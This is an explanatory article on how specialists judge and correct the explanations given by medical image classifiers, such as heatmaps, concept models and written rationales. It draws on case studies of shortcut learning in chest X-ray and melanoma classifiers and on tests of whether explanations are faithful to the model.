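# Specialist feedback on machine explanations in medical image classification

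## Classifiers, explanations and the feedback a specialist can give

A medical image classifier is a program that takes an image of a patient, such as a chest X-ray, a mammogram or a photograph of a skin lesion, and returns a label with a probability. Many classifiers also return an explanation of the label, which may be a heatmap over the image, a list of findings, similar images from earlier patients or a few sentences of text. Specialist feedback is what a doctor who knows such images well gives in response to the explanation, ranging from a score out of five to a corrected drawing. Classifiers are already on the market, and *CheXthought* (Sharma, Long and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 35 chest X-ray devices had clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in early 2026.

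In a constructed case, a 70-year-old man comes to an emergency department with a cough and a fever, and a radiographer takes a chest X-ray. The hospital's classifier labels it pneumonia with a probability of 0.91. The accompanying heatmap is almost dark over the lungs and brightest over the man's right shoulder, near the metal letter R that the radiographer placed there to mark the side. A senior radiologist looks at the film and the heatmap and objects that pneumonia is an infection of the lung, so a shoulder cannot show it. The only suspicious thing she sees on the film is a faint haze at the base of the right lung. She would have reported possible pneumonia herself, so she disputes only the explanation and accepts the label.

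### From pixels to a probability

Pfeuffer et al. (2023), in *Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning*, worked with radiologists and lung physicians from a European university hospital to build a classifier that sorts chest X-rays into normal, Covid-19 pneumonia and other viral pneumonia. They shrank each X-ray to 224 by 224 pixels (about 50,000 pixels) and fed the brightness values into a network of eight layers. The first five layers are convolutional, which means that each slides small filters across its input and records how strongly each filter's pattern occurs at each position. Early filters respond to edges and to patches of light and dark, and later ones respond to combinations of these. The last three layers weigh and combine all the responses into one score per class, and a final step rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

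The network learns its filters from labelled films. Developers run the films through the network, and an optimisation procedure adjusts tens of millions of numerical weights, a little at a time, so that the correct label scores higher. Developers can print every weight afterwards, but none has a name such as "consolidation" (the radiologist's word for lung tissue full of fluid), and the output for a single film depends on all of them at once. Dagnaw, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Image Analysis*, and many others call such networks black boxes for this reason.

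The procedure also rewards only the right label, so a pattern that merely occurs alongside pneumonia in the training films works as well as signs of pneumonia itself. Researchers call such a pattern a shortcut. Pfeuffer et al. found one in their own classifier, which relied heavily on the letter R to identify Covid-19 cases.

### Four kinds of explanation

In *Explainable Deep Learning Methods in Medical Image Classification*, Patrício, Neves and Teixeira (2022) divide explanations in this field into visual, concept-based, example-based and textual types. Typical examples are, respectively, saliency maps, concept models, prototype models and written rationales.

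A saliency map is a heatmap meant to show which regions influenced the output. The commonest method, Grad-CAM, starts from a late convolutional layer, whose output is a stack of small grids $A_1, A_2, \dots$, each recording where in the film one learned pattern occurs. For every grid it computes how much the pneumonia score $y$ would rise if the values in the grid rose slightly, and averages this over the $H \times W$ cells to get a weight $w_k$. It then adds up the grids by weight and keeps the positive part:

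$$w_k = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{x,y'} \frac{\partial y}{\partial A_k(x,y')}, \qquad L(x,y') = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k w_k A_k(x,y')\Big)$$

Software stretches the grid $L$ over the film and colours it. The grid can be very coarse. The chest X-ray network used in *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) has a grid of 7 by 7 cells. On a film 35 centimetres wide, each cell is 5 centimetres across, so a bright cell over the shoulder may also cover the top of the lung. The map in the constructed case also does not show whether the network responded to the letter R, the bone or a fold of skin at the shoulder. In the interviews in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists valued the heatmap for showing which areas the AI had flagged as suspicious, but some also wanted to know how it had reached its answer.

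A concept model first scores a fixed list of clinical findings, then computes the label from those scores alone. *Radiologist-Guided Causal Concept Bottleneck Models for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (2026) describes one with 11 findings and six labels. A single board-certified radiologist chose the findings and specified which go with which disease. For the man with the cough, such a model might show consolidation 0.88 and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) 0.06. It could not show a shoulder, because no finding on the list stands for one. If the letter R had pushed up the consolidation score, the radiologist would see only the high score.

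Prototype models justify a label by comparing the image with stored patches of training images. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes the steps for a chest X-ray. The network extracts features from the film, compares those at every position with each stored patch, keeps the highest similarity for each patch, and computes the label from these similarities. Here the radiologist would see a square cut from the man's shoulder next to a square from an earlier patient's film, with a score for their similarity. That might tell her more than the heatmap, since a letter R in both squares would be hard to miss. Prototypes are not always shown to the reader this way, though. Le and colleagues found that only 26 of the 101 core papers in their survey give explicit explanations by image part or by case, and that four of those 26 test whether the explanations are faithful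 to the model.

A written rationale states the findings and the reasoning behind the label. Kayser and colleagues produced theirs from the same network that made the diagnosis. The network condenses the film into its 7 by 7 grid and computes the labels from it before any text is written. A text generator then receives the grid and the predicted label, and writes a sentence in the style of the radiology reports it was trained on. In the constructed case, the sentence might read "hazy opacity at the right lung base, consistent with pneumonia", with no mention of the shoulder, although the heatmap comes from the same network.

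Large language models that take images as input often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving the label, but the label may not depend on that reasoning. Sharma and colleagues cite earlier work in which such text was often disconnected from the model's internal computation, and models that scored well on image benchmarks without receiving any image. The text may not even match the label. *A User-Centric Analysis of Explainability in AI-Based Medical Image Diagnosis* (Wagner and Schlippe, 2026) illustrates the report type of explanation with a film labelled atelectasis (collapse of part of a lung), but the accompanying report never mentions atelectasis and describes a small pneumothorax (air outside the lung).

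Developers can add a saliency map to almost any finished network, but they have to build a concept or prototype model that way from the start. Some researchers therefore consider built-in explanations more trustworthy. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that built-in interpretability is a claim that needs the same tests as any other explanation.

### Plausibility, faithfulness and explanation correctness

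Plausibility is how well an explanation agrees with what a specialist considers good reasons. In an example from *Evaluating Explainability*, by Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues at the FDA (2026), a heatmap for pneumonia is plausible if it highlights the parts of the lungs where a radiologist would expect to see signs of the disease. One of the paper's measures is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two marked regions share divided by the area they cover together. If the heatmap's bright region covers 40 square centimetres, the radiologist's outline covers 30, and they share 20, then together they cover 50 and the IoU is 20/50, or 0.4. If the heatmap highlights a shoulder and the radiologist outlines the base of a lung, the regions don't overlap and the IoU is 0.

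Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what determined the model's output. Some authors, including Lago and colleagues, call it fidelity. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it by looking at the explanation, because anyone who already understood the model would not need one. Tests of faithfulness therefore alter the model or its input. *Soft-CAM* (2025) divides the image into 33-by-33-pixel patches, covers them one after another, starting with the brightest on the heatmap, and records how far the model's confidence drops at each step. A steep drop means that the highlighted patches mattered to the output. Covering words in a text explanation does not affect an image classifier, so text requires a different method. *WeNLEX* (2026) trains a text generator so that an X-ray generated from its sentences gives the classifier nearly the same internal features as the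 original X-ray.

Kayser and colleagues use the term "explanation correctness" for whether what an explanation conveys about the image is clinically true, regardless of what the model used. They had three radiologists rate it from 1 to 7.

The constructed case can show that an explanation may have one of the three properties without the other two. Suppose that the classifier did respond to the letter R, and that a CT scan the next day shows both lungs clear. The haze at the lung base was then only overlapping soft tissue, and the radiologist's first reading was mistaken. The heatmap over the shoulder is faithful but implausible, and it is false if anyone reads it as marking signs of pneumonia. Lago and colleagues give a similar example in the 2025 preprint of their framework, in which a flawed classifier separates sick from healthy patients by patient information in the background of the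 image, and the heatmap shows this.

If the sentence about a hazy opacity at the right lung base replaces the heatmap, the radiologist finds it convincing because it matches her own reading. It is still untrue, and the haze played no part in the output. A sentence such as "the heart is of normal size" would be true, but it gives no reason to suspect pneumonia, and the classifier did not use heart size either.

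Of these failures, the convincing sentence is probably the most worrying. Jacovi and Goldberg say that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case when someone acts on it, as when a judge reads a prediction of reoffending. Heatmaps carry the same risk. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that a map can overlap with a lesion because of the image's structure or the way software prepared the image. In that case, the model may have used something else.

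### What a specialist can give back

The quickest form of feedback is a rating. In the evaluation of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps for films that the model had classified correctly. They rated the heatmaps 4.39 out of 5 on average for clinical plausibility and noted model attention to visible artefacts in 9. Specialists can also rate each part of the output separately, which shows differences that a single score would hide. The readers in *RadPRISM* (2026) rated each finding, each attention map (a kind of heatmap) and each retrieved snippet of an old report. For chest drains in one public collection of films, they judged the finding wrong in 15.3% of 98 rated cases and the map wrong in only 4.1%.

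A specialist can comment on what is wrong with an explanation, either in free text ("this is the shoulder") or by answering set questions. In a lung cancer study, *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images*, three radiologists considered whether each heatmap marked clinically significant tumour areas, whether it missed anything of concern and whether it highlighted irrelevant features. In the pneumonia case, a specialist would answer that the heatmap did not mark the clinically significant area, missed something of concern and highlighted irrelevant features.

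In the remaining forms of feedback, the radiologist replaces all or part of the explanation with a better one. She can redraw the region, here by outlining the haze at the lung base. With a concept model, she can edit a finding, for instance by lowering consolidation from 0.88 to 0.3, and the second stage can then recompute the label immediately. She can also rewrite a written rationale, which provides the most information and takes the most time. In a similar task, Sharma and colleagues had 501 radiologists and trainees dictate their reasoning from scratch while tracing the regions they were looking at, which took a median of 5.3 minutes per film. *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (Teso, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) lists further forms from outside medicine, such as supplying counterexamples or changing a model's weights directly.

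### Three uses of the feedback, and the evidence for each

The man in the emergency department needs a diagnosis now, so the radiologist first uses her objection to decide his case. She may discount the classifier's label because its apparent reason is absurd, or she may disregard the heatmap and go by the film. Explanations help here if doctors get more films right with them than without, and finding that out takes a reader experiment. Kayser and colleagues ran one in which 85 doctors and medical students judged 80 films each: 20 with only the label, 20 with a saliency map, 20 with a text explanation and 20 with both. The labels were right 70% of the time, so that participants could do better by spotting the wrong ones. High ratings for an explanation are a poor substitute for such an experiment, because people may prefer a type that leads them to misread the model.

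The objection may also point to a fault in the classifier that will affect other patients. Some of the evidence is argument about when an odd heatmap implies an odd model and when the heatmap itself is at fault. Some comes from known-answer tests, in which researchers plant a shortcut in the training images and check whether the explanation reveals it. Case studies such as the one with the letter R show that people have found real faults this way, but they cannot show how often an objection is a false alarm.

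The third use is to retrain the model on the correction. A retraining experiment tests this by comparing a model that learned from the corrections with the same model without them. The source of the test films matters a good deal. Pfeuffer et al. expected their first classifier to do well on films from the collection they had trained it on, and to fail on films from regions where the letter R does not go with Covid-19. If a radiologist mistakenly outlines a harmless haze, she may misjudge one patient, but a model trained on her outline may repeat the error on many others. For this reason, *Explanation-Based Human Debugging of NLP Models* (2021) advises developers to rely on feedback from several people and to let them check it before it changes the model.

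Rating studies and interviews inform all three uses less directly. Ratings measure how plausible specialists find an explanation and, when several specialists rate the same one, how much they agree. Interviews show what radiologists want to see and what they would be willing to correct during a working day. *Exploring Radiologists' Expectations of Explainable Machine Learning Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) proposes a loop in which radiologists revise predictions and comment on explanations, and developers feed the revisions back into the model. A single objection could then serve all three uses if the hospital records it in enough detail. A note that reads "heatmap wrong" is enough for the radiologist to set the heatmap aside that day, but a developer cannot learn from it where on the film she would have looked.

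## What a specialist's objection can show about a model

In the constructed case, the heatmap was brightest over the man's shoulder, and the radiologist objected that a shoulder cannot show pneumonia. A developer may conclude that the classifier detects pneumonia from something irrelevant and will make errors on other patients. That conclusion needs three premises. The radiologist must be right that nothing in the highlighted region bears on pneumonia. The heatmap must be faithful, meaning that the region did influence the output. Finally, the classifier must have used the region as a sign of pneumonia, in a way that will cause errors on other films.

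If all three are true, the classifier has a shortcut, as Pfeuffer et al. found with the letter R. But a specialist may also object when one of them is false.

### Other causes of an objection

The explanation method may misrepresent what the model relied on. A classifier can base its output on the haze at the lung base while the heatmap highlights the shoulder, perhaps because the method responds to any bright object with sharp edges. A radiologist who objects is then right about the heatmap, but her objection gives the developer no reason to distrust the classifier.

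The specialist may be mistaken. In the constructed case the haze was only soft tissue, so she would have been wrong to criticise a heatmap for ignoring it. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2025) offers modest evidence that such judgements vary. It describes software that edits a real chest X-ray to add a finding. A radiology resident and a board-certified radiologist checked 800 edited films between them. For emphysema and small lung nodules, they saw the requested finding in only 76% and 70% of cases, and the two readers' results were inconsistent. The films were artificial, so some of the inconsistency may come from poor edits. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on clinical decision support, adds that clinicians may have no agreed ground truth for some questions.

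The model may also use a real sign of disease that specialists do not know. This cause has the least evidence, but it is plausible. Cooke and colleagues note that networks can accurately estimate a patient's age, sex and body size from an image. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature salience* that an explanation method tuned to highlight the regions experts have marked may miss features that the model uses but the experts do not know about. A specialist who rejects every unfamiliar region would also dismiss such features.

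Clark and colleagues describe another possibility, in which the model uses an irrelevant feature for a good purpose. Suppose that a translucent label lies across the lung base on some films and brightens the tissue beneath it. A good classifier has to subtract the label's effect, so a faithful heatmap may highlight the label even though it carries no information about pneumonia. Clark and colleagues advise against "correcting" such a model, because the change could reduce its accuracy for no benefit.

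### How much one heatmap should count

Invented numbers show how these causes compete. Suppose that 20% of classifiers of a certain type have a shortcut outside the lungs. A heatmap from a classifier with the shortcut shows its main heat outside the lungs 70% of the time. One from a classifier without it does so 30% of the time, for any of the other reasons. Out of 100 classifiers, 20 have the shortcut, and 14 of these produce an off-lung map on a given film. So do 24 of the 80 others. The chance that a classifier with an off-lung map has the shortcut is therefore

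$$P(\text{shortcut}\mid\text{off-lung map})=\frac{0.2\times 0.7}{0.2\times 0.7+0.8\times 0.3}=\frac{0.14}{0.38}\approx 0.37.$$

The radiologist's objection nearly doubles the estimated probability that the classifier uses a shortcut, which is a good reason to investigate. That probability is still below 50%.

If she found heat outside the lungs on four more films, she still shouldn't be almost certain of a shortcut, because all five maps come from one classifier and one explanation method. Whatever misplaced the heat on the first film has probably misplaced it on the others. If the method always highlights metal letters, for example, it will do so on every film that has them. If the five maps were independent evidence, each would multiply the odds of a shortcut by 70/30, and the chance of one would reach about 95%.

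To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose that some combinations of classifier and method put the heat outside the lungs on 90% of films, and the rest do so on 10%. Three quarters of the classifiers with a shortcut belong to the 90% group, as do one quarter of those without. The chance of an off-lung map on a single film is still 70% with a shortcut and 30% without. Five off-lung maps in a row make it almost certain that the classifier is in the 90% group, but membership in that group is only three times as common among classifiers with a shortcut as among those without. The chance of a shortcut therefore rises to 43%, and even a thousand more off-lung maps would not raise it further.

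The developer would learn much more by covering the letter R and running the film again. This might lower the pneumonia score sharply in 90% of classifiers with the shortcut and in 5% of those without it. If so, and if the test errs independently of the heatmap, a sharp drop raises the chance that the classifier has the shortcut from 37% to about 91%.

Cooke and colleagues ran a test of this type in the other direction. They added one finding to each of a set of normal chest X-rays and recorded how the predictions for other findings changed. In Ark+, a large general-purpose chest X-ray model, adding a lung mass raised the predictions for every other finding by between 20 and 58 percentile points. They conclude that the model uses one disease as a shortcut to others. For most of the added findings, the editing also produced an unrequested enlarged heart in 35% to 50% of the films, so part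 of the rise may be legitimate. Even so, the method tests the classifier directly and needs no heatmap.

### Testing explanation methods on models with known reasons

The 70% and 30% above are invented, but researchers can test how a real explanation method behaves with and without a shortcut. To do this, they need models whose basis for classifying images they already know, either because the models have learned nothing useful or because the researchers planted a shortcut in them.

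Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used models of the first sort. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, starting at the output layer and working backwards, and compared the saliency map at each step with the original. Once the network has lost what it learned, a faithful map should look quite different. Maps from Grad-CAM and plain gradients (how much the score changes with each pixel) changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation, a gradient variant that discards negative values on the way back through the network, did not.

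The second test in "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" used networks trained to memorise shuffled labels. These networks could only guess on new images, yet Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as one would expect from a working classifier. An edge detector, which traces outlines without using a classifier, also produced images strikingly similar to some saliency maps. People who judge maps by eye could easily approve of either.

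Researchers still use the weight check, for example in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), but its results need careful interpretation. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that they depend on the images used. Guided Backpropagation also passed when the images were specially built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Passing also does not prove that a map is faithful in general, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong areas.

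In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues planted shortcuts in images. In one experiment, a network estimated bone age from hand X-rays, and the researchers pasted a hospital tag reading "MGH" onto every X-ray in the pre-puberty class. To confirm that the network relied on the tag, they pasted it onto X-rays that the network had placed in other classes and counted how often the answer changed to pre-puberty. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if the rate was below 10% for every shortcut they tested.

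On films that carried the tag, the four saliency methods highlighted it when the network relied on it, but they also tended to highlight it when the network ignored it. The researchers compared each map with an ideal map showing only the tag, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and random images score close to 0. Depending on the method, networks that relied on the tag scored between 0.65 and 0.81, and networks that ignored it scored between 0.46 and 0.61. A radiologist who saw the tag highlighted would therefore have learned rather little about whether the network relied on it.

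The researchers judged that the maps did not reliably reveal the fault on films without the tag. The methods performed poorly when the shortcut was a blurred background, even if the researchers knew what to look for.

The 2022 study also asked 200 people to rate from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a model for use. The participants were not clinicians, although about half had trained a machine learning model, and they assessed a dog breed classifier. The faulty model's median rating was 4 without an explanation and 3 with each of three types of explanation, so the explanations made people somewhat more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among participants who knew about the possible shortcuts beforehand, only those given explanations in terms of named concepts gave it a median rating of 2.

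*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposed another measure for the same problem and concluded, more hopefully, that some explanations may help detect shortcuts nobody has identified in advance. The two studies may be less opposed than their titles suggest, because a measure may pick up a difference between the explanations of faulty and sound models that a person looking at one model's heatmaps cannot see.

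Clark and colleagues then tested what determines which parts of an image a heatmap highlights. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs under three conditions. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures, so it was a useful shortcut. In the second, it appeared on half of each and was useless. In the third, the training pictures had no watermark. The networks in the first condition learned the shortcut, since their AUROC (a measure of how well a model separates two classes, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark was no longer associated with dogs.

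The researchers then used five popular methods to produce heatmaps for the same test pictures with and without the watermark. In every training condition, including the one without watermarks, the watermark's area typically received about twice the average heat when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. The watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in heat, depending on the method, while whether it had been a useful shortcut or irrelevant in training explained at most 3%.

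In the pneumonia example, this would bring the two rates close together. If off-lung heat appeared in 70% of cases with a shortcut and 65% without, one such map would raise the chance of a shortcut only from 20% to 21%. Chest X-ray heatmaps may not be that bad, since Clark and colleagues used pets, a single network design and default settings, and their five methods did not include Grad-CAM. But a metal letter on a dark film is about as conspicuous as a watermark, and passing the weight check does not show that Grad-CAM avoids the problem.

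### An audit of melanoma classifiers

Explanations based on clinical findings don't require anyone to interpret a bright patch, but they also need known-answer tests. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) reported a detailed set of these tests in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*. Their audit uses an image generator with seven "knobs", one for each feature, such as pigmentation or visible blood vessels, on a checklist that dermatologists use to assess moles. They turn one knob from 0 to 1, leave the other settings alone and record how the classifier's melanoma score changes. If the score rises with pigmentation, the audit reports that the classifier responds to pigmentation.

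To check the audit itself, the researchers trained control classifiers, each to detect a single feature that a working audit should identify. Before the first run, they decided that in each of two such controls, this feature had to have the largest positive effect, and the effect had to be significant, for at least three of four sets of starting values for the image generator. A third control, trained on shuffled melanoma labels, had to show only small effects.

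The audit failed. The pigmentation control passed for all four starting points, but the control for blue-whitish veil, a hazy blue area over a mole, passed for none.

The veil control was largely at fault. Rahman and colleagues had trained it to separate the quarter of images with the highest veil scores from the quarter with the lowest, but almost no image had a veil. The two groups differed little in veil (0.33 standard deviations) and much more in blood vessels (1.22). The control had apparently learned the features that accompany a veil, and the audit reported them. It was also one of three controls that did not adjust their own feature well.

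They then built 16 better controls for the four features whose knobs worked best, by pairing images that differed in one feature and matched closely on the other six. The audit recovered the right feature in all 16, while concept activation vectors, an established alternative, recovered it in 11. That method finds the direction in a network's internal values that separates images with a feature from random images, then tests whether a small move in this direction would raise the score. It had passed the flawed veil control only because its example images came from the same misleading scores.

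The 16 successes call for some caution because Rahman and colleagues designed the matched controls after the first rule had failed, although they fixed the new rules before running the tests. The same model also labelled both these controls and the generator's training images. With labels from a second model, the audit recovered 12 of 12 for three features, and the fourth had too few image pairs to test. The knobs also don't isolate single features, since turning up pigmentation raised the measured veil by more than it raised pigmentation.

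Rahman and colleagues trained 18 classifiers on shuffled labels, so none could have learned from its labels what melanoma looks like. About 13% of the audit's tests on them were still positive and significant, and the rule for passing a control would have accepted 4 of the 18 as pigmentation detectors. They attribute the false positives to a statistical test that counted each generated image as separate evidence when it should have counted classifiers. The radiologist with five heatmaps from one model would make the same mistake by counting each heatmap as separate evidence. Comparing effect sizes with those in the shuffled-label classifiers separated most of the real controls from the false ones.

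The finding that more pigmentation raised the real melanoma classifiers' scores held up well after these checks. It was true of all 15 classifiers trained on the main dataset and all six trained on another. It also agrees with an earlier audit by DeGrave and colleagues, who had dermatologists interpret the generated images. Rahman and colleagues had no dermatologists to confirm what their knobs changed.

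### When the specialist approves

The reverse error is to trust a model because its explanation looks plausible. In the first set of invented numbers, heat inside the lungs appears in 30% of classifiers with an off-lung shortcut and 70% of those without one. One reassuring map therefore lowers the chance of a shortcut only from 20% to about 10%, and further maps have the same weakness as before.

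This check would also miss some shortcuts. In their 2022 study, Adebayo and colleagues cite a hip fracture network that relied on the type of scanner, which has no specific location on the film. The shortcut that Cooke and colleagues found in Ark+ lies inside the lungs. If a classifier gives a high score for pneumonia because of a lung mass, the heat map will highlight abnormal lung tissue, and a radiologist may well accept it.

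In 2021 Ghassemi and colleagues made a general argument against relying on explanations of this sort in health care. According to Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2022), in *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare*, Ghassemi and colleagues accept that explanations can be useful for studying a model's general behaviour. They object to using them for an individual patient, because the doctor often cannot tell whether the explanation for that one image is sensible and has to rely on unsupported intuition. Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, draw out the further point that even a perfect account of how a model reached its answer does not show that the answer is true. An explanation can therefore make a doctor more confident in an answer without providing evidence for it. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations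 containing no information about the system produced about as much self-reported trust as genuine ones.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument applies mainly to certain kinds of data. If an explanation of a prediction from a health record singles out the patient's blood glucose, that variable has a clear meaning, and a doctor can consider whether the explanation makes sense. They concede that images are different. If a heatmap highlights a kidney, the doctor sees a kidney, but she cannot know that the model responded to it as a kidney. The argument therefore still applies to heatmaps on chest X-rays. Their reply might work for concept models, whose findings have names, but a name guarantees little if the letter R can raise the score for consolidation.

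Hatherley and colleagues defend explanations that are only approximate. They point out that human experts often give reasons that do not match how they reached a judgement, and people rely on those reasons anyway. They also cite a study in which radiologists found lung lesions more accurately with saliency maps than with the AI's output alone. This is a fair answer to the claim that unfaithful explanations must be useless, since a heatmap may help simply by drawing attention to a spot worth a second look. But it gives a radiologist who likes the map no reason to believe that the model reasoned well.

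The main alternative to explaining a system is testing whether it works. Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether clinical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. They think doctors can appraise an unexplained system much as they appraise a drug trial, for example by comparing their patient with the people in the training data. One counterargument they quote is that results for AI systems are less likely to hold in new settings than results for drugs. A model for diabetic eye disease had surpassed specialists during its development, but poor lighting at a hospital in Thailand made many images ungradable.

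That difficulty lends some support to another of Cinà and colleagues' replies, that individual users can notice and report problems that affect the whole model. A radiologist at a hospital that has just installed a classifier may be the first to see a heat map highlight the letter R, because the hospitals that tested the classifier marked their films differently. The developer can follow up on her objection by covering the letter on a large batch of films and running them again, though the objection alone does not establish that the model is using a shortcut.

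## Case studies of specialists finding faults through explanations

The letter R was the first of the faults that Pfeuffer et al. found in their pneumonia classifier. Their paper describes four rounds of training and review, which they call loops, and records who noticed each fault.

### The viral pneumonia project

The team's computer scientists and information systems researchers worked in Frankfurt and Darmstadt, and its physicians worked at Frankfurt's university hospital. The team started with a public collection of 2,905 chest X-rays, of which 1,341 were normal, 1,345 showed viral pneumonia from causes other than Covid-19, and 219 showed Covid-19. It used half of the X-rays for training and a quarter for the final test.

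In loop 1, the classifier labelled 91% of the test X-rays correctly. Other groups had published similarly encouraging results from the same collection, and many projects stop once they have such results. Pfeuffer et al. also made Grad-CAM heatmaps, which led them to notice the letter R marked on X-rays. They could only guess why the marker was associated with Covid-19. Hospitals in badly hit regions may have had machines that added it automatically. Another possible explanation is that patients with Covid-19 often lay face down, which makes it practical to put the marker on the detector.

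In Loop 2, the team tried to stop the classifier from using such marks. On the physicians' advice, they asked crowdworkers (people hired for small tasks) to watch an instruction video and then outline the torso, lungs and throat on nearly 3,000 films. The team then retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on anything outside the outlines. Accuracy rose to 94.5%.

The classifier correctly identified 91% of viral pneumonia films, up from 83%, but its share of correctly identified Covid-19 films fell from 96% to 89%. The test set had only 54 Covid-19 films, so the fall amounts to about four films and may be due to chance. It could also have happened because the classifier had been using the letter R to help identify Covid-19 and no longer did.

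Three computer scientists, three information systems researchers and four physicians then met online to look at new heatmaps, which were finer than the Grad-CAM maps and used colour to show whether an influential spot was dark or bright on the original film. Even the non-experts could see patterns. On normal films the influential spots were dark areas between the ribs, on viral pneumonia films they were bright areas, and on Covid-19 films they formed a cloud of dots over the lungs. Only the physicians wondered why some maps also marked the shoulders.

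The marked areas coincided with growth plates, the zones of cartilage near the ends of a child's bones, which close as the skeleton matures. Growth plates help a radiologist judge a young patient's age but have nothing to do with pneumonia. The team checked the collection and found that every normal film and every viral pneumonia film came from a child, while the Covid-19 films came mainly from older adults. The network could pick out most Covid-19 cases by telling adults from children.

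Age explains only part of the 94.5% accuracy. The normal and viral pneumonia films both came from children, so age could not help the classifier tell them apart, and these two groups made up 673 of the 727 test films. A classifier that got every Covid-19 film wrong and all the others right would still have scored 93%. Overall accuracy therefore barely reflected the fault the physicians had found, even though it affected the detection of Covid-19, the part of the task that mattered most during the pandemic.

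The region penalty had not removed this fault. The crowdworkers had outlined the torso as well as the lungs, so the shoulder joints may well have been inside a permitted region. Outlining only the lungs might not have helped much, because a small child's lungs and ribs also differ from an adult's. The paper's example of a highlighted growth plate is the loop 1 heatmap with the letter R, so the sign of the second fault may have been visible while the team was dealing with the first.

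The data lacked healthy adults, and changing the outlines could not fix that, so the team needed different films. In loop 3a they dropped the Covid-19 class and trained a classifier on the children alone, which reached 93.9%. But the collection did not identify patients, so films of the same child could have ended up in both the training set and the test set. If so, the network could have scored well by recognising the child. Loops 1 and 2 may have the same problem.

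For loop 3b, the team used a collection of about 112,000 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health. They removed films that were heavily cropped, blurred, too dark, too bright, or full of tubes and other foreign material, and kept 594 films without findings and 512 with pneumonia. They added the 219 Covid-19 films from the first collection. The classifier's accuracy was 67%. The team also tested it on 243 Covid-19 films from a hospital in Hannover, which it distinguished poorly from other pneumonia. They then stopped the project to rethink it, an outcome termed "Abort and Realign" in their method.

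The drop from 94.5% to 67% does not measure how much the age difference had helped the earlier classifier. The new classifier had fewer than half as many films, and the paper's overview of the loops lists no outlines or penalty for it. The pneumonia class may also have included bacterial cases. The team had not fully removed the original problem either. The Covid-19 films still came from a different source than the other two classes, so the network could have used any consistent difference between the sources.

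The clouds of dots turned up again in loop 3b. Pfeuffer et al. suggest that they may mark changes in blood vessels caused by Covid-19, which human readers would find hard to see on the film. This is possible, but the clouds first appeared in a classifier that could recognise Covid-19 by the patient's age, and nobody tested whether the dots affected its output. The physicians questioned the shoulders because shoulders were out of place, whereas the dots were in the lungs, where physicians expect disease, and were given a medical interpretation.

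### Dermatologists describe what changed

The heatmaps in Frankfurt showed that something about the shoulder affected the classifier's output, but the physicians had to work out what it was. A counterfactual image gives specialists more information. It is a real image altered until the classifier labels it differently, so a specialist can compare it with the original and name the difference.

DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, used such images to audit five classifiers that tell melanoma from harmless lesions that resemble it. Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection were smartphone apps for the public. ModelDerm and DeepDerm came from academic work. A later version of ModelDerm has European approval, and DeepDerm reproduces a well-known "dermatologist-level" classifier. The researchers built the fifth,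 SIIM-ISIC, modeling it on a competition winner. A journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*, followed in 2023.

To make the images, they trained a generator $G$ for each classifier $f$. They divided the classifier's scores, which run from 0 (benign) to 1 (malignant), into ten bins numbered 0 to 9. Given an image $x$ and a requested bin $c$, the generator had to satisfy

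$$f(G(x,c)) \approx \frac{c}{10}+0.05, \qquad G(G(x,c),c_x)\approx x,$$

where $c_x$ is the bin of the original image. The first condition requires the altered image to get a score near the middle of the requested bin. The second requires the generator to be able to undo its own change, which keeps the lesion recognisable. A further network, trained to spot generated images, pushed the results towards looking real.

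The researchers enforced the second condition less strictly than earlier work had, lowering its weight from 100 to 3 so that the differences were large enough for people to see. How much an image changes therefore depends partly on the weight the auditors choose.

DeGrave and colleagues used a generator to make two versions of each real image, one that the classifier labeled benign and one that it labeled malignant. Comparing the two versions is safer than comparing either with the original, because a generator that slightly blurs its images will blur both. After discarding images with visible defects, they had pairs based on 92 ordinary photographs and 100 dermoscopic images (taken through a magnifying instrument that shows deeper layers of the skin).

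Two board-certified dermatologists, each with six years of experience, judged the pairs independently. They did not know which version was which or which classifier it came from. For each pair, they said which image looked more like melanoma and listed the differences. They described the first 100 pairs in their own words. The researchers grouped these descriptions into a menu for the remaining pairs, and the dermatologists could still add new ones. Twenty pairs took about half an hour, so 192 images for each of five classifiers took each dermatologist roughly 24 hours.

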